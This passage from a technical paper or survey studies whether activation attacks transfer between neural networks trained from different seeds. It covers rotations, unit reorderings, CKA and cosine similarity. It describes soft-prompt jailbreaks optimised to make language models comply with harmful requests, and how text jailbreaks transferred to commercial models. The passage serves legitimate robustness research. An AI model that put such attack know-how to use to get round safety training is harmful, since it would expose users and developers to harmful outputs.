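A linear map therefore captures much of the relation but misses a significant part of it. Restricting the map to a rotation makes the fit only slightly worse, which makes Gupta and colleagues' choice of a rotation more reasonable.

Nelson and colleagues also proved a result for earlier layers. If two networks have the same outputs, and the layers after the one being compared change small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, then a rigid motion (a rotation, reflection or shift) relates the two networks' activations up to an error proportional to √(2L + L²). The relation is exact when L is 0, but √(2L + L²) is already 0.46 when L is 0.1. A classifier that reduces thousands of activations to ten scores has to shrink many directions heavily, so the guarantee is probably weak for such a network.

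### The rotation must be random with respect to the readout

The average ratio of zero depends on Q having no tendency to preserve w. There is some reason to expect this, because if the initial weights come from a bell curve, every rotated version of a starting network is as likely as the original. In a layer that treats all directions alike, plain gradient descent keeps those versions rotated copies of each other throughout training, so the sibling's readout is equally likely to point in any direction. Units that apply max(0, ·) break this symmetry, and so do optimisers such as Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how far convolutional networks differ by reorderings and transformers by rotations.

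In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) fitted the best rotation between one seed of Pythia-70m, a small language model with a 512-dimensional residual stream, and each of eight other seeds, at seven places in the network. By a standard measure of distance, the fitted rotations were on average 31.99 from the identity matrix, compared with 32.00 for a random rotation. Their eigenvalues, which give the angles by which they turn different planes, also matched those of random rotations.

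The distance depends only on the average cosine between a direction and its rotated copy, taken over any full set of perpendicular directions. That average was about 0.0006, so attacks spread evenly over all directions would have an average transfer ratio of almost zero.

But the test can barely detect a single shared direction, and wᵀQ = wᵀ requires only one. A rotation that preserved w and scrambled the other 511 directions would be at a distance of about 31.97 from the identity, which is within the range of 31.94 to 32.03 that covers the middle 80% of McCann's measurements. The eigenvalues can't establish whether the rotation preserves w either, because they don't show how it is oriented relative to w. The simplest direct test would be to compute the cosine between the two networks' readouts, or between their gradients at a hidden layer.

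Convolutional layers restrict Q in another way. A unit that responds to the top left of the image in one network corresponds to units that respond to the top left in networks trained from other seeds, so Q can mix channels but not positions. If the same random rotation of C channels applied at every position, the variance of the ratio would be at most 1/C. ResNet18's layers have between 64 and 512 channels, so the standard deviation would be at most 0.125 in the narrowest and 0.044 in the widest. Transfer would still be poor, but the formula should use the number of channels rather than the tens of thousands of activations in the layer.

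### Hidden layers with nonlinear layers after them

Only the last hidden layer usually has a linear readout. For an earlier layer, let a be the original's activations and r the rest of the network. An exact twin has activations Q⁻¹a and first multiplies them by Q, then applies r. If an attacker adds δ, the twin's output is

r(Q(Q⁻¹a + δ)) = r(a + Qδ).

So the twin still reacts to δ exactly as the original would react to Qδ, whether or not r is linear. If Q is a uniformly random rotation, Qδ is random noise of the same L2 length as δ. The theory therefore predicts that, for any layer and any size of attack, a transferred perturbation will do as much damage as random noise of equal length, on average over such twins. The random-noise control missing from the image classifier experiment would test this directly.

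The formulas for the transfer ratio also require δ to be small. The original's output then changes by about g · δ, where g is the gradient of r at a, and the twin's changes by about g · Qδ. All the earlier results hold with g in place of w, but only for one input at a time, because g, unlike w, varies with the input.

For larger perturbations, the approximation can fail badly. The exact change in the original's output is δ times the average gradient along the straight path from a to a + δ. In the twin, the corresponding path runs from a to a + Qδ and passes through different gradients, so no single vector can replace w in both networks. When McCann replaced the output of each of Pythia-70m's six blocks with its average value, the changes in loss predicted from the local gradient had a correlation of only 0.05 with the measured changes and were 10 to 100 times too small. Averaging the gradient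 along the path raised the correlation to 0.98, which is expected because that method gives the exact change apart from numerical error.

A transferred attack can increase the loss on average even when its average effect on the score is zero. In the lighting network, lowering a score of 0.3 by 2 adds 1.31 to the loss, while raising it by 2 removes only 0.46. An attack that did either with equal probability would increase the loss by 0.43 on average. A small positive transfer ratio measured by the loss therefore doesn't prove that two networks share any directions.

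Ratios above 1 are also possible without any stretching if the perturbation was not the best attack on its source network. When δ is nearly perpendicular to w, it barely affects the source, and a random rotation will usually turn it towards w. This may partly explain why McCann found that steering vectors from one Pythia seed changed the outputs of other seeds 1.8 to 10 times as much as they changed the source's.

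## Similar geometry is not the same as shared coordinates

Researchers often compare what two networks have learned by computing a similarity score from their activations. The best-known score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), is designed to ignore rotations of the activation space, so two layers can get a perfect score even when an attack on one has no effect on the other.

### Three ways to compare two layers

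To compare two layers, we run the same N inputs through both networks. Input i produces the activation vector aᵢ in the first network and bᵢ in the second. The vectors aᵢ are the rows of the matrix X, and the vectors bᵢ are the rows of Y.

Average cosine similarity compares the two vectors for each input directly:

average cosine = (1/N) Σᵢ (aᵢ · bᵢ) / (‖aᵢ‖ ‖bᵢ‖)

The average cosine similarity between two networks' activation vectors on the same inputs is 1 if the vectors always point the same way. It is computed by multiplying each unit's activation in one network by the activation of the same-numbered unit in the other, so it depends on the coordinates and requires layers of equal width.

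CKA compares relations between inputs instead. We first centre the activations by subtracting each unit's average over the inputs. Then K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ are tables containing the dot product of every pair of inputs, one table for each network, and

CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² · Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²).

*Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) points out that this score is the cosine of the angle between the two tables. It runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the two networks arrange the inputs in a similar pattern. If a rotation Q turns X into XQ, the table becomes XQQᵀXᵀ, which equals XXᵀ, so the score stays the same.

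A Procrustes fit finds the rotation or reflection Q that minimises the sum of squared differences between the entries of XQ and Y. The best Q is UVᵀ, where U and V come from the singular value decomposition XᵀY = UΣVᵀ. U and V are rotations or reflections, and Σ is diagonal. The distance left after the fit is also a measure of dissimilarity, one of dozens that Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) review in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*.

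The lighting network and its twin, which differ by a quarter-turn, show how far these measures can disagree. Here are their activations for three pictures:

| Brightness of the two halves | Original's activations | Twin's activations |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.5) | (0.7, 0.4) | (0.4, −0.7) |
| (0.5, 0.6) | (0.4, 0.7) | (0.7, −0.4) |
| (0.1, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.1, −0.1) |

For the first picture, the dot product of the two activation vectors is 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 0. The dot product is also 0 for the other two pictures, so the average cosine is 0.

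After centring, the original's three points are (0.3, 0), (0, 0.3) and (−0.3, −0.3), and the twin's are (0, −0.3), (0.3, 0) and (−0.3, 0.3). In both networks, the first two points have a dot product of 0, and each has a dot product of −0.09 with the third. The tables K and L are identical, so CKA is 1. A Procrustes fit recovers the quarter-turn and leaves no error.

The most damaging change to the original's activations, (−0.2, +0.2), had no effect on the twin. So the average cosine predicts the transfer ratio of 0 here, but CKA does not.

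Whether a measure should ignore rotations depends on its purpose. Klabunde and colleagues give the example of word representations whose axes have fixed meanings, such as a scale from "bright" to "dark", where it makes no sense to treat rotated versions as equivalent. The same is true of an activation attack, because each of its numbers is meant for a particular unit.

### From identical coordinates to any linear map

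The possible relations between two layers can be put in order from strict to loose:

| Relation between the layers | What can differ | Average cosine | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| Reordering | The order of the units | Can be below 1 | 1 |
| Rotation or reflection | The directions of the axes | Anything from −1 to 1 | 1 |
| Any invertible linear map | The axes and the amount of stretching | Anything from −1 to 1 | Can be below 1 |

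Each relation in the table includes the ones above it. For example, a reordering is a special kind of rotation or reflection. The best fit therefore stays the same or improves as we move down the table, but any improvement may come partly from having more adjustable numbers. With 512 units, a rotation has 130,816 of these and a general linear map has 262,144.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced CKA to compare networks. They argued against measures that are unaffected by every invertible linear map, partly because almost any two layers look equivalent under such measures when the layers have more units than there are inputs.

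*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reports that CKA detected the similarity between corresponding layers of networks trained from different seeds, while several other common measures did not. This is compatible with the failure of activation attacks to transfer between these networks, because CKA would be equally high whether or not the networks shared their axes.

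CKA does well at the job it was designed for. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested which measures give higher scores to pairs of image models with the same architecture and training method than to pairs from different families. Across 35 models, CKA's average scores for the two kinds of pair were 3.9 standard deviations apart, compared with 3.6 for a measure based on matching individual units. Unrestricted linear maps separated the families less well, which suggests that a good linear fit is fairly weak evidence that two networks are alike.

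### How much each relation explains in trained networks

The rotation and linear fits described above for image classifiers and language models came from Nelson and colleagues. They also fitted reorderings and tested masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of an image. Errors are again given as fractions of the activation cloud's diameter.

| Pair | After the best reordering | After the best rotation and overall scaling | After the best linear map |
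|---|---|---|---|
| Two ResNet-18 classifiers | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 |
| Masked autoencoders, first pair | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 |
| Masked autoencoders, second pair | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 |
| Two Pythia-160M language models | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 |

The reorderings could also flip the sign of any unit. One of the pairs of autoencoders combined models of different sizes.

Allowing a rotation instead of a reordering of units removed about a third of the error for Pythia and roughly half for the other two pairs, so these networks don't seem to hold the same units in a different order. Allowing any linear map removed more than half of the remaining error for the autoencoders, far more than for the other two pairs, so the autoencoders' activations seem to differ by stretching as well as rotation.

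Nelson and colleagues don't report the error without any fitting, which would be the most relevant figure for an unmodified attack. That error should be at least about as large as the error after reordering, since leaving every unit in place is one of the possible reorderings. They also measured the errors on the same examples they used for fitting, which favours the more flexible maps. They looked only at the last hidden layer of the classifiers and language models, so the results may not hold for earlier layers.

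Nelson and colleagues also tried to find matching axes without fitting a rotation between the networks. They used independent component analysis on each network separately to find axes along which the activations are as statistically independent as possible, then matched the axes between networks by reordering them and flipping signs. This achieved between 25% (Pythia) and 59% (one pair of autoencoders) of the improvement that the best rotation gave over a plain reordering. The activations of two networks therefore share some preferred directions, even though those directions don't coincide with the same units.

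In another experiment, Nelson and colleagues trained pairs of small autoencoders on handwritten digits and varied how much the decoder distorted distances. The less it distorted them, the closer the two networks came to differing by only a rotation, as their theorem predicts. But this would not make an attack transfer, because the rotation could still be large.

### Soft prompts on separate language models

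Gupta and colleagues compared similarity scores with transfer most directly. Their activation attack on language models used soft prompts optimised to make a model comply with harmful requests.

Gupta and colleagues tested eight independently developed models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. A soft prompt fits only models whose activation vectors have the same length, so they compared models within three groups: two models with a vector length of 2,048, three with 4,096 and three with 5,120. They attacked each model five times. Another language model graded how harmful and helpful the answers were, and the researchers compared the grades with and without the attack.

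The soft prompts hardly affected the other models in each group. But their success on the source model also varied a lot from one attempt to the next, and a prompt that barely works on its source has little effect to transfer. Gupta and colleagues say this instability limits their conclusions, though prompts that worked well on the source also failed on the other models.

Besides their seeds, these models differ in developer, training data, vocabulary and safety training, and any of these differences could make an attack fail. Still, they don't block every kind of attack. In earlier work that Gupta and colleagues cite, text jailbreaks optimised on Vicuna, an open model, raised the same kind of score by around 24% on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The comparison is only rough because that was a separate experiment on different models.

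### Soft prompts on versions of one model

Gupta and colleagues then fine-tuned one Llama 3 model with about 3 billion parameters on three datasets, for up to 800 steps each, and saved a copy every 200 steps. With the original, this gave 13 closely related models.

Soft prompts transferred strongly between them, and many worked as well on the target as on the source. This was true for versions from the same fine-tuning run and for versions trained on different datasets. As before, success on the source varied a lot between attempts.

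To compare the models' activations, Gupta and colleagues ran 100 samples of web text through them:

| Models compared | Average cosine | CKA | Transfer of soft prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 versions of one Llama model | Above 0.9 | Above 0.99 | Strong |
| Independently developed models of equal width | Below 0.05 | About 0.4 to 0.99 | Very little |

A cosine of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of 26 degrees, and a cosine of 0.05 to 87 degrees, which is nearly perpendicular. The average cosine cleanly separates the fine-tuned versions from the independent pairs, but CKA does not, because some independent pairs scored about as high as the fine-tuned versions. Soft prompts still failed to transfer between the models in those pairs.

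This fits the theory well, but it doesn't isolate the effect of coordinates. The 13 versions are alike in almost every other way too, with nearly the same weights and most of the same learning, so they would probably share many weaknesses even if transfer didn't depend on shared coordinates.

A cleaner test would compare a Llama model with a copy whose residual stream units are in a random order, with the weights adjusted so that both models give the same answer to every text. Only the coordinates would differ. Text jailbreaks would work equally well on both, but a soft prompt made for the original would put its numbers in the wrong places in the copy. Gupta and colleagues suggest that such random reorderings might serve as a defence, but they did not test one.

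### Why some of the high CKA scores may be misleading

There are two reasons to doubt that the independent models with a CKA of 0.99 arrange text in almost the same way and differ only by a rotation.

The formula Gupta and colleagues print leaves out the centring step, so any large vector that a model adds to its activations for every input raises the score. If each of two models gave a single fixed activation vector for every text, they would score exactly 1, even if the two vectors were perpendicular.

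The number of samples is also small compared with the number of units, and Klabunde and colleagues note that the standard estimate of CKA especially needs a correction in this situation. For two unrelated sets of random numbers, spread evenly over D units and measured on N inputs, the uncorrected score is about D / (D + N), which is 0.98 for 4,096 units and 100 inputs.

Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, so the inflation should be less extreme. The method also doesn't give every pair a high score, since some independent pairs scored only about 0.4. But a score of 0.99 on 100 samples is not good evidence of shared geometry. Either way, a high CKA score, at least when computed this way, doesn't mean that an attack will transfer.

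### The same pattern in vision transformers

*Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (Son, Jung and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer case of similar geometry in different coordinates. It compares two vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches. The two had the same architecture and width but different training sets of images and captions.

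CKA was high across corresponding layers, but the average cosine similarity was extremely low. Son and colleagues then computed a Procrustes fit for each layer using 100 images. Each image supplies a vector for every patch, so the fit used many more than 100 examples. After the fit, cosine similarity rose substantially and CKA remained high. No rotation could have aligned the models' activations closely if they had organised images in unrelated ways, so a large part of the mismatch was a difference in coordinates.

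Son and colleagues tried to reuse one model's fine-tuning by adding the resulting weight changes directly to the other model. The other model's average accuracy on eight image tasks fell from 62.2% to 54.2%, although the same changes had greatly improved the model they came from. The experiment changed weights rather than activations, but both kinds of change depend on the coordinates in which the network was trained. The two transformers did not share their training data, which makes the result less relevant to sibling networks.

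### No threshold for the average cosine

None of this establishes how high the average cosine has to be for an attack to transfer. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, the related models scored above 0.9 and the independent models below 0.05, with no models in between. They describe both of their similarity measures as heuristics that have not been proven to capture transfer. They also plot the scores at layer 5, whereas soft prompts enter before the first layer.

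Sibling networks would be a natural next test because they differ less than the independent models and share no weights. The activations of the Pythia siblings that McCann compared differ by something close to a random rotation, so the siblings should have a cosine near zero.

A threshold found for language models might not apply to image classifiers. Many layers in classifiers set negative activations to zero, and vectors without negative entries tend to point in broadly similar directions. If the values follow a bell curve before this step, the activations of two unrelated layers will have an average cosine of about 0.32.

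The average cosine also doesn't reliably predict transfer, because it covers all the directions in which activations vary, while an attack depends on the directions that the later layers are sensitive to. Suppose a layer has 512 units, its activations are spread evenly over all directions, and the output depends only on the direction w. If a sibling's activations are the mirror image of the original's along w and otherwise identical, the average cosine is 0.996, but an attack along w has a transfer ratio of −1. Under the rotation described earlier, which keeps w and scrambles everything else, attacks transfer perfectly, although the average cosine is only about 0.002.

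Neither case is likely to arise by chance in ordinary training, so the average cosine may still be a useful guide. But comparing the two networks' gradients is the more direct test.

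## Convolutional networks: units in a different order and units with no match

Convolutional classifiers such as ResNet18 apply ReLU, the function max(0, ·), to each unit's weighted sum separately, so a network can hold the same units in a different order but can't use an arbitrary set of axes. If siblings differed only in that order, an attacker could repair an activation attack by moving each entry of the perturbation to the matching unit. Experiments on matching units suggest this would only partly work, because many units have no clear counterpart in a sibling.

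### What the next layer can undo

The lighting network computes two sums, z₁ = 2x₁ − x₂ and z₂ = 2x₂ − x₁, and applies ReLU to each. The next layer can undo a swap of the two units or a positive rescaling, such as tripling one sum. It can't undo multiplication of a sum by a negative number, because max(0, −z) is zero wherever z is positive.

A rotation doesn't work either. Rotating the sums by 45 degrees gives (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and (z₁ + z₂)/√2. Here is what happens to two pictures lit from the right:

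| Brightness of the two halves | Sums | Original score | Rotated sums | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.6) | (0.4, 0.7) | −0.3 | (−0.21, 0.78) | (0, 0.78) |
| (0.4, 0.7) | (0.1, 1.0) | −0.9 | (−0.64, 0.78) | (0, 0.78) |

The original network scores the pictures differently. After the rotation, ReLU gives them identical activations, so no later layer can tell them apart.

*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) proves that if applying an invertible matrix before ReLU always has the same effect as applying some invertible matrix after it, the first matrix can only reorder units and multiply them by positive factors. Residual connections, which add an earlier layer's output to a later one's, restrict the choice further because the layers they join must use the same order. A huge number of equivalent networks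 still remains. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) puts the number of reorderings of ResNet50 at about 10^55,109.

### Retraining does not repair a rotated layer

The proof covers only exact equality on every possible input, so the later layers might learn to compensate for a rotation on real images. Godfrey and colleagues tested this on a five-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They transformed one layer, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest. A random rotation of the channels reduced accuracy significantly more than a random reordering with rescaling did.

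Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, went further with a network of the same type that was 92% accurate. They rotated the first layer at random, froze it and retrained all the others. Then they rotated and froze the second layer, retrained again, and so on through the network. Accuracy fell about as much as when they froze the same layers at random initial weights, so the rotations removed most of the benefit of training those layers. The error grew with depth, and the first few layers were relatively resistant. Rotating and freezing a single layer also increased the error significantly.

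So a trained network depends on its own axes, but a network trained from a different seed could depend just as heavily on a different set. Only comparing the two networks can show whether it does.

### Looking for each unit's counterpart

Li, Yosinski and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in *Convergent Learning* (2015). They trained four networks based on AlexNet, an influential image classifier, on ImageNet from different initial weights. All four reached about 58.7% accuracy. For every pair of units in the same layer of two networks, they computed the correlation between the units' activations across the validation images. They treated each channel in a convolutional layer as one unit.

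They then paired the units in two ways. One gave each unit its best partner, even if several units ended up sharing that partner. The other paired the units one to one, choosing the pairs that made the total correlation as high as possible. For many units the two methods agreed, and the best pairs in each layer looked like near-perfect copies of each other. Other units had no good partner at all:

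| Convolutional layer | Channels | Units with no partner above a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% |
| 2 | 256 | 37% |
| 3 | 384 | 63% |
| 4 | 384 | 92% |
| 5 | 256 | 75% |

Using correlation to match units doesn't seem to explain this. Li and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the matching with mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relations.

A unit without a match may still help represent a feature that several units in the other network represent together. Li and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which one network represents faces with six units and another with five. One-to-one matching would then pair the sixth unit with an almost unrelated one. They also found real groups of unequal size, such as four units in one network and three in another that responded to green objects.

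To measure this, they predicted each unit's activation from a weighted sum of the other network's units, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. In the second layer, an average of 2.5 units predicted each unit almost as well as all 256 did, with an error of 0.392 compared with 0.372. Many of the differences in the early layers therefore seem to be regroupings of a few units rather than rotations of the whole layer.

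In layers 3 to 5, predictions were poor even with every unit available. Li and colleagues couldn't fully explain why, though their fitting procedure may have contributed. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) reports that a single fitted linear layer (with an added constant) can connect the early part of one convolutional network to the later part of another trained from a different seed, with close to the original performance. In later layers, a Procrustes fit did as well as an unrestricted least-squares fit. Both networks therefore contain most of the information the classifier needs, even where individual units don't match.

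Matched units can also differ in scale. A unit that responded to horizontal lines had an average activation of 121.8 in one of Li and colleagues' networks, while similar units in two others averaged about 27. Adding 10 to these averages would raise them by 8% in the first network and 37% in the other two. Batch normalisation probably reduces these gaps in ResNet18, but its learned scales can still differ between networks trained from different seeds.

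### Averaging two networks after reordering

Ainsworth and colleagues instead judged reorderings by averaging the weights of two sibling networks and measuring how well the result performed. Before averaging, they reordered one network's units to fit the other's and adjusted its weights so that it still computed the same function. Averaging without reordering usually ruins accuracy because it combines weights that belong to unrelated units.

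They tried three ways of choosing the order. The first matched units by their activations, much as Li and colleagues had done. The second used only the weights, going through the layers repeatedly and improving the order of the units in one layer at a time, which took seconds to a few minutes. The third searched directly for an order that gave the averaged network a low loss, and it was the slowest and most accurate.

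The loss barrier measures the result of reordering. It is the highest loss on the straight line between the two networks' weights, minus the average loss of the two endpoints. After reordering, the barrier was zero for simple networks on handwritten digits and for very wide versions of ResNet20 on CIFAR-10. It fell by 67% on ImageNet, and a barrier also remained for networks of ordinary width on CIFAR-10.

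Wide siblings do not seem to be nearly the same network with its units in a different order. Brown and colleagues tested this by measuring the correlation between matched units in versions of ResNet20 up to 32 times the usual width. The barrier shrank with width, as before, but the correlation stayed almost flat and well below 1.

Another reason wide networks are easier to average seems to be that they tolerate noise better. Brown and colleagues found that the barrier shrank with width even when they didn't reorder the units. Averaging a trained network with a random one also did less damage at greater widths. A low barrier is therefore weak evidence that units match, and an activation attack needs matching units to transfer.

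A poor search for the right order probably doesn't explain the remaining mismatch. *Progressive Permutation Alignment with Temperature-Controlled Spectral Sharpening* (2026) tested matching methods on shuffled copies of trained networks, including a ResNet18, where a perfect order exists. Matching by weights recovered every unit's position. Siblings are harder to match than exact copies, but for a given table of correlations, standard algorithms always find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation, even when that total is low.

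### Two baselines for nearly the same measurement

Brown and colleagues also found that, at all but the smallest width, matched units were more strongly correlated between two untrained networks with random weights than between two trained networks. They take this as evidence against the idea that training leads networks with different seeds to the same units.

*Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) reached a more positive conclusion with nearly the same measure. Its method lets a unit split its match among several partners, so the method can compare networks of different sizes. For networks of equal size, it gives the average correlation under the best one-to-one matching.

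They compared sibling ResNet20 networks trained on CIFAR-10, then gradually rotated one network's activations towards a random set of axes. The matched correlation was highest with the original axes and fell steadily with rotation, in both an early and a late layer. The same happened between ResNet20 and VGG16, which have different architectures, and between networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on the related dataset CIFAR-100. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) describes a later study by Khosla and colleagues that found the same for networks trained on images and on sound.

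These findings are compatible because the baselines differ. Rotating a trained network keeps its geometry and changes only the axes, so Khosla and Williams's comparison shows that units in networks trained from different seeds line up better than arbitrary axes would. An untrained network also has a different geometry. Its units may respond mostly to a few simple properties of an image, such as overall brightness, in which case almost every unit would have a close partner. A high correlation between untrained networks would then be weak evidence about whether training produces matching units.

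Khosla and Williams's result doesn't show that training causes the alignment, since ReLU makes the unit axes special even before training. Applying their rotation to untrained networks would help separate the effect of training from that of ReLU. Alignment above chance can also be far from complete, and an attack that relies on thousands of units needs most of them to match.

### When a rotation fits well

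Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Shared Representational Geometry Across Neural Networks*, emphasise rotations instead. They trained ten small convolutional networks and ten ResNet18s on each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For each group of ten, they fitted a rotation for each network to map its activations into a shared space, and tested the fit on separate images. At the last hidden layer of the small networks, the shared space accounted for 91% of the variance on CIFAR-10 and 89% on CIFAR-100. The fit was worse in earlier layers and in ResNet18.

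Comparing one network's activations with another's revealed no meaningful structure without the fitted rotations, so the ten ResNet18s that Gupta and colleagues attacked probably have a similar mismatch.

A reordering is a special kind of rotation or reflection, so a good fit by rotation doesn't rule it out. Lu and colleagues didn't measure how much a reordering alone would explain. In Nelson and colleagues' fits to two ResNet-18s, however, a reordering alone left nearly twice the error of the best rotation.

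The last hidden layer is a special case, though, because a linear readout can undo any rotation. Most of its variance may also lie in the few directions that separate the classes. With ten classes, nine directions are enough to separate the class averages, and a rotation can align those directions between two networks even if their individual units have little in common.

Godfrey and colleagues compared the two kinds of map by their effect on accuracy, which is closer to what matters for an attack. They connected the early layers of one network to the later layers of another trained from a different seed, using 32 pairs of five-layer networks that were about 91% accurate. With an unrestricted linear map of the channels, the combined network was almost as accurate as the originals. When the map could only reorder and rescale channels, accuracy fell by less than 10 percentage points at all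 but one ReLU layer.

Reordering and rescaling therefore account for a substantial part of the difference between siblings in these small networks. But classifiers tolerate noise in their hidden layers, so a combined network can be fairly accurate even if the map reproduces many of the units poorly.

### Why only some units might match

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) may explain the partial match. It proves that if two networks' sums before ReLU are linearly related at two successive layers, every "used" unit in one network has a counterpart in the other, up to a change of scale. A unit is used if some inputs switch it on, others switch it off, and the next layer gives it some weight. The counterpart must exist because ReLU bends a unit's response at the point where the unit switches on, and if the two networks had these bends in different places, a linear map could not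 relate their next layers.

The share of units with a counterpart is therefore at least m/d, where d is the number of units in the layer and m is the smallest number of used units that can solve the task equally well. If a task needs 100 units, the theorem guarantees counterparts for at least a quarter of the units in a 400-unit layer and an eighth in an 800-unit layer. This fits Brown and colleagues' finding that extra width does not improve the match, although a lower guarantee doesn't mean the true share is lower.

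The theorem requires an exact linear relation, which real siblings don't have. Yamins and Nayebi also prove an approximate version and cite measurements showing that siblings of a network similar to AlexNet were close to linearly related before each ReLU and much less so after it. Yet Li and colleagues found that 92% of units in the fourth layer of such networks had no partner with a correlation above 0.5. Either that layer needs only a small share of its units, or the linear relation is not close enough for the approximate version to guarantee much.

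### Freezing two early blocks

Brown and colleagues found a simple way to align the units of two networks. They trained one network, copied its first few blocks into another, froze them, and trained the remaining layers from new random weights. Freezing only two blocks significantly raised the correlation between matched units. This worked for ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and for a vision transformer on ImageNet.

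They also joined the early layers of one network directly to the later layers of the other, with no fitted map or reordering. Sharing two frozen blocks made these joined networks considerably more accurate. This test is stricter than matched correlation because each unit has to work in place of the unit at the same position in the other network.

Residual connections may be part of the reason. The later blocks add to the frozen blocks' output instead of replacing it, which favors keeping the axes that output uses. Brown and colleagues removed the ReLU that follows each residual connection in ResNet-20 to check whether this effect needs a path with no ReLU, and the results were largely the same. Both versions kept the residual connections, so the comparison doesn't test whether the connections matter.

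An activation attack should transfer much better between two such networks than between siblings, because the attack also depends on each unit having the same role in the same position. But the two networks share trained weights, so they are not siblings in the sense used here.

### What reordering an attack could recover

A different order alone would make most activation attacks fail. A random reordering leaves, on average, one unit in its original place, whatever the layer's size, so nearly every number in the perturbation reaches the wrong unit. If the readout's weights average zero, the expected transfer ratio is zero, as calculated earlier.

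If order and scale were the only differences, an attacker could fix both. Suppose a sibling of the lighting network stores (4h₂, h₁) and has the readout (−0.25, 1), so that it computes the same score. The attack (−0.2, +0.2) lowers the original's score by 0.4:

| Perturbation added to the sibling | Change in its score | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged: (−0.2, +0.2) | +0.25 | −0.63 |
| Reordered: (+0.2, −0.2) | −0.25 | 0.63 |
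| Reordered and rescaled: (+0.8, −0.2) | −0.4 | 1 |

The last perturbation is larger in absolute terms, but not relative to the sibling's larger activations.

Reordering helps less when some units have no counterpart in the other network. Suppose that a share p of the units have exact counterparts, the rest have none, and the two groups are equally sensitive on average. Under an L2 limit, the best attack on the source network then has an expected transfer ratio of p after correct reordering. The part of the attack meant for unmatched units changes unrelated units in the other network, where its effects tend to cancel out.

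The attacker can do more harm to the target by perturbing only the matched units. With the same budget, this does √p times as much harm to each network as the best attack does to the source, where p is the fraction of units that match. If a quarter of the units match, the harm to the target rises from 25% to 50% of that maximum.

Units in trained networks match to varying degrees, so p has no exact value. Correlations on ordinary images also measure how similarly two units respond, while an attack depends on how later layers use those units. Two units can therefore respond to the same images but affect the network's output differently.

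The conclusion that reordering would restore only part of an attack is an inference, because Gupta and colleagues added each perturbation to the sibling networks unchanged, and the matching studies compared or transferred ordinary activations, not attacks.

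## Transformers: rotated hidden states and steering vectors across seeds

In a transformer, nonlinear functions such as ReLU act inside the layers, not on the residual stream that connects them. Each layer multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies its nonlinear function, and adds its output back through another matrix. We can therefore rotate the whole stream and adjust the matrices without changing the model's outputs. Transformers trained from different seeds can differ in far more ways than the reordering and rescaling that convolutional networks allow, and McCann's experiments on small language models suggest that they do.

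### Rotating the whole stream

Write the stream as x and a layer as x + W_out σ(W_in x), where W_in reads the stream, σ is the nonlinear function and W_out writes the result back. Let Q be any rotation or reflection, and let a twin model hold Qᵀx instead of x. If we replace W_in with W_inQ and W_out with QᵀW_out, the twin computes

Qᵀx + QᵀW_out σ(W_inQQᵀx) = Qᵀ(x + W_out σ(W_in x)).

QQᵀ is the identity, so σ receives the same numbers in both models, and the twin's stream is still a rotated copy after the layer. *ARO* (2026) gives the rule for a whole transformer: matrices that read the stream change one way and matrices that write to it change the other way. The rule also covers the matrix that turns words into vectors at the start and the one that turns vectors into next-word scores at the end. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) reports a numerical check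 in which the results agreed to about 14 decimal places. Rotating the stream without adjusting the matrices changed the function.

The one complication is normalisation, which a transformer applies to the stream before each layer. A common version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root-mean-square of its entries, which a rotation doesn't change. But the model usually then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain, and that step depends on the axes.

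Suppose the stream is (3, 4) and the gains are 2 and 1. Normalising gives (0.85, 1.13), and multiplying by the gains gives (1.70, 1.13). If we first rotate the stream a quarter-turn clockwise, to (4, −3), then apply the same steps and rotate the result back, we get (0.85, 2.26).

The solution is to multiply the gains into the next matrix before rotating anything, as *QuaRot* (2024) does to compress language models. LayerNorm, an older method that Pythia uses, also subtracts the average of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to absorb that step into the neighbouring matrices too.

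*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) tested this on a language model with about 200 million parameters, trained with a single shared gain. Random rotations changed the model's loss, which was about 3.02, by much less than changing the seed does. As shown earlier, an activation attack would not work after such a rotation.

### Adam makes the axes special, but not shared

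The architecture permits almost any rotation, but Elhage and colleagues found that training still favors some axes over others. At a typical layer of their model, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes took extreme values. If the model stored its features along random directions, large values would be spread over many coordinates.

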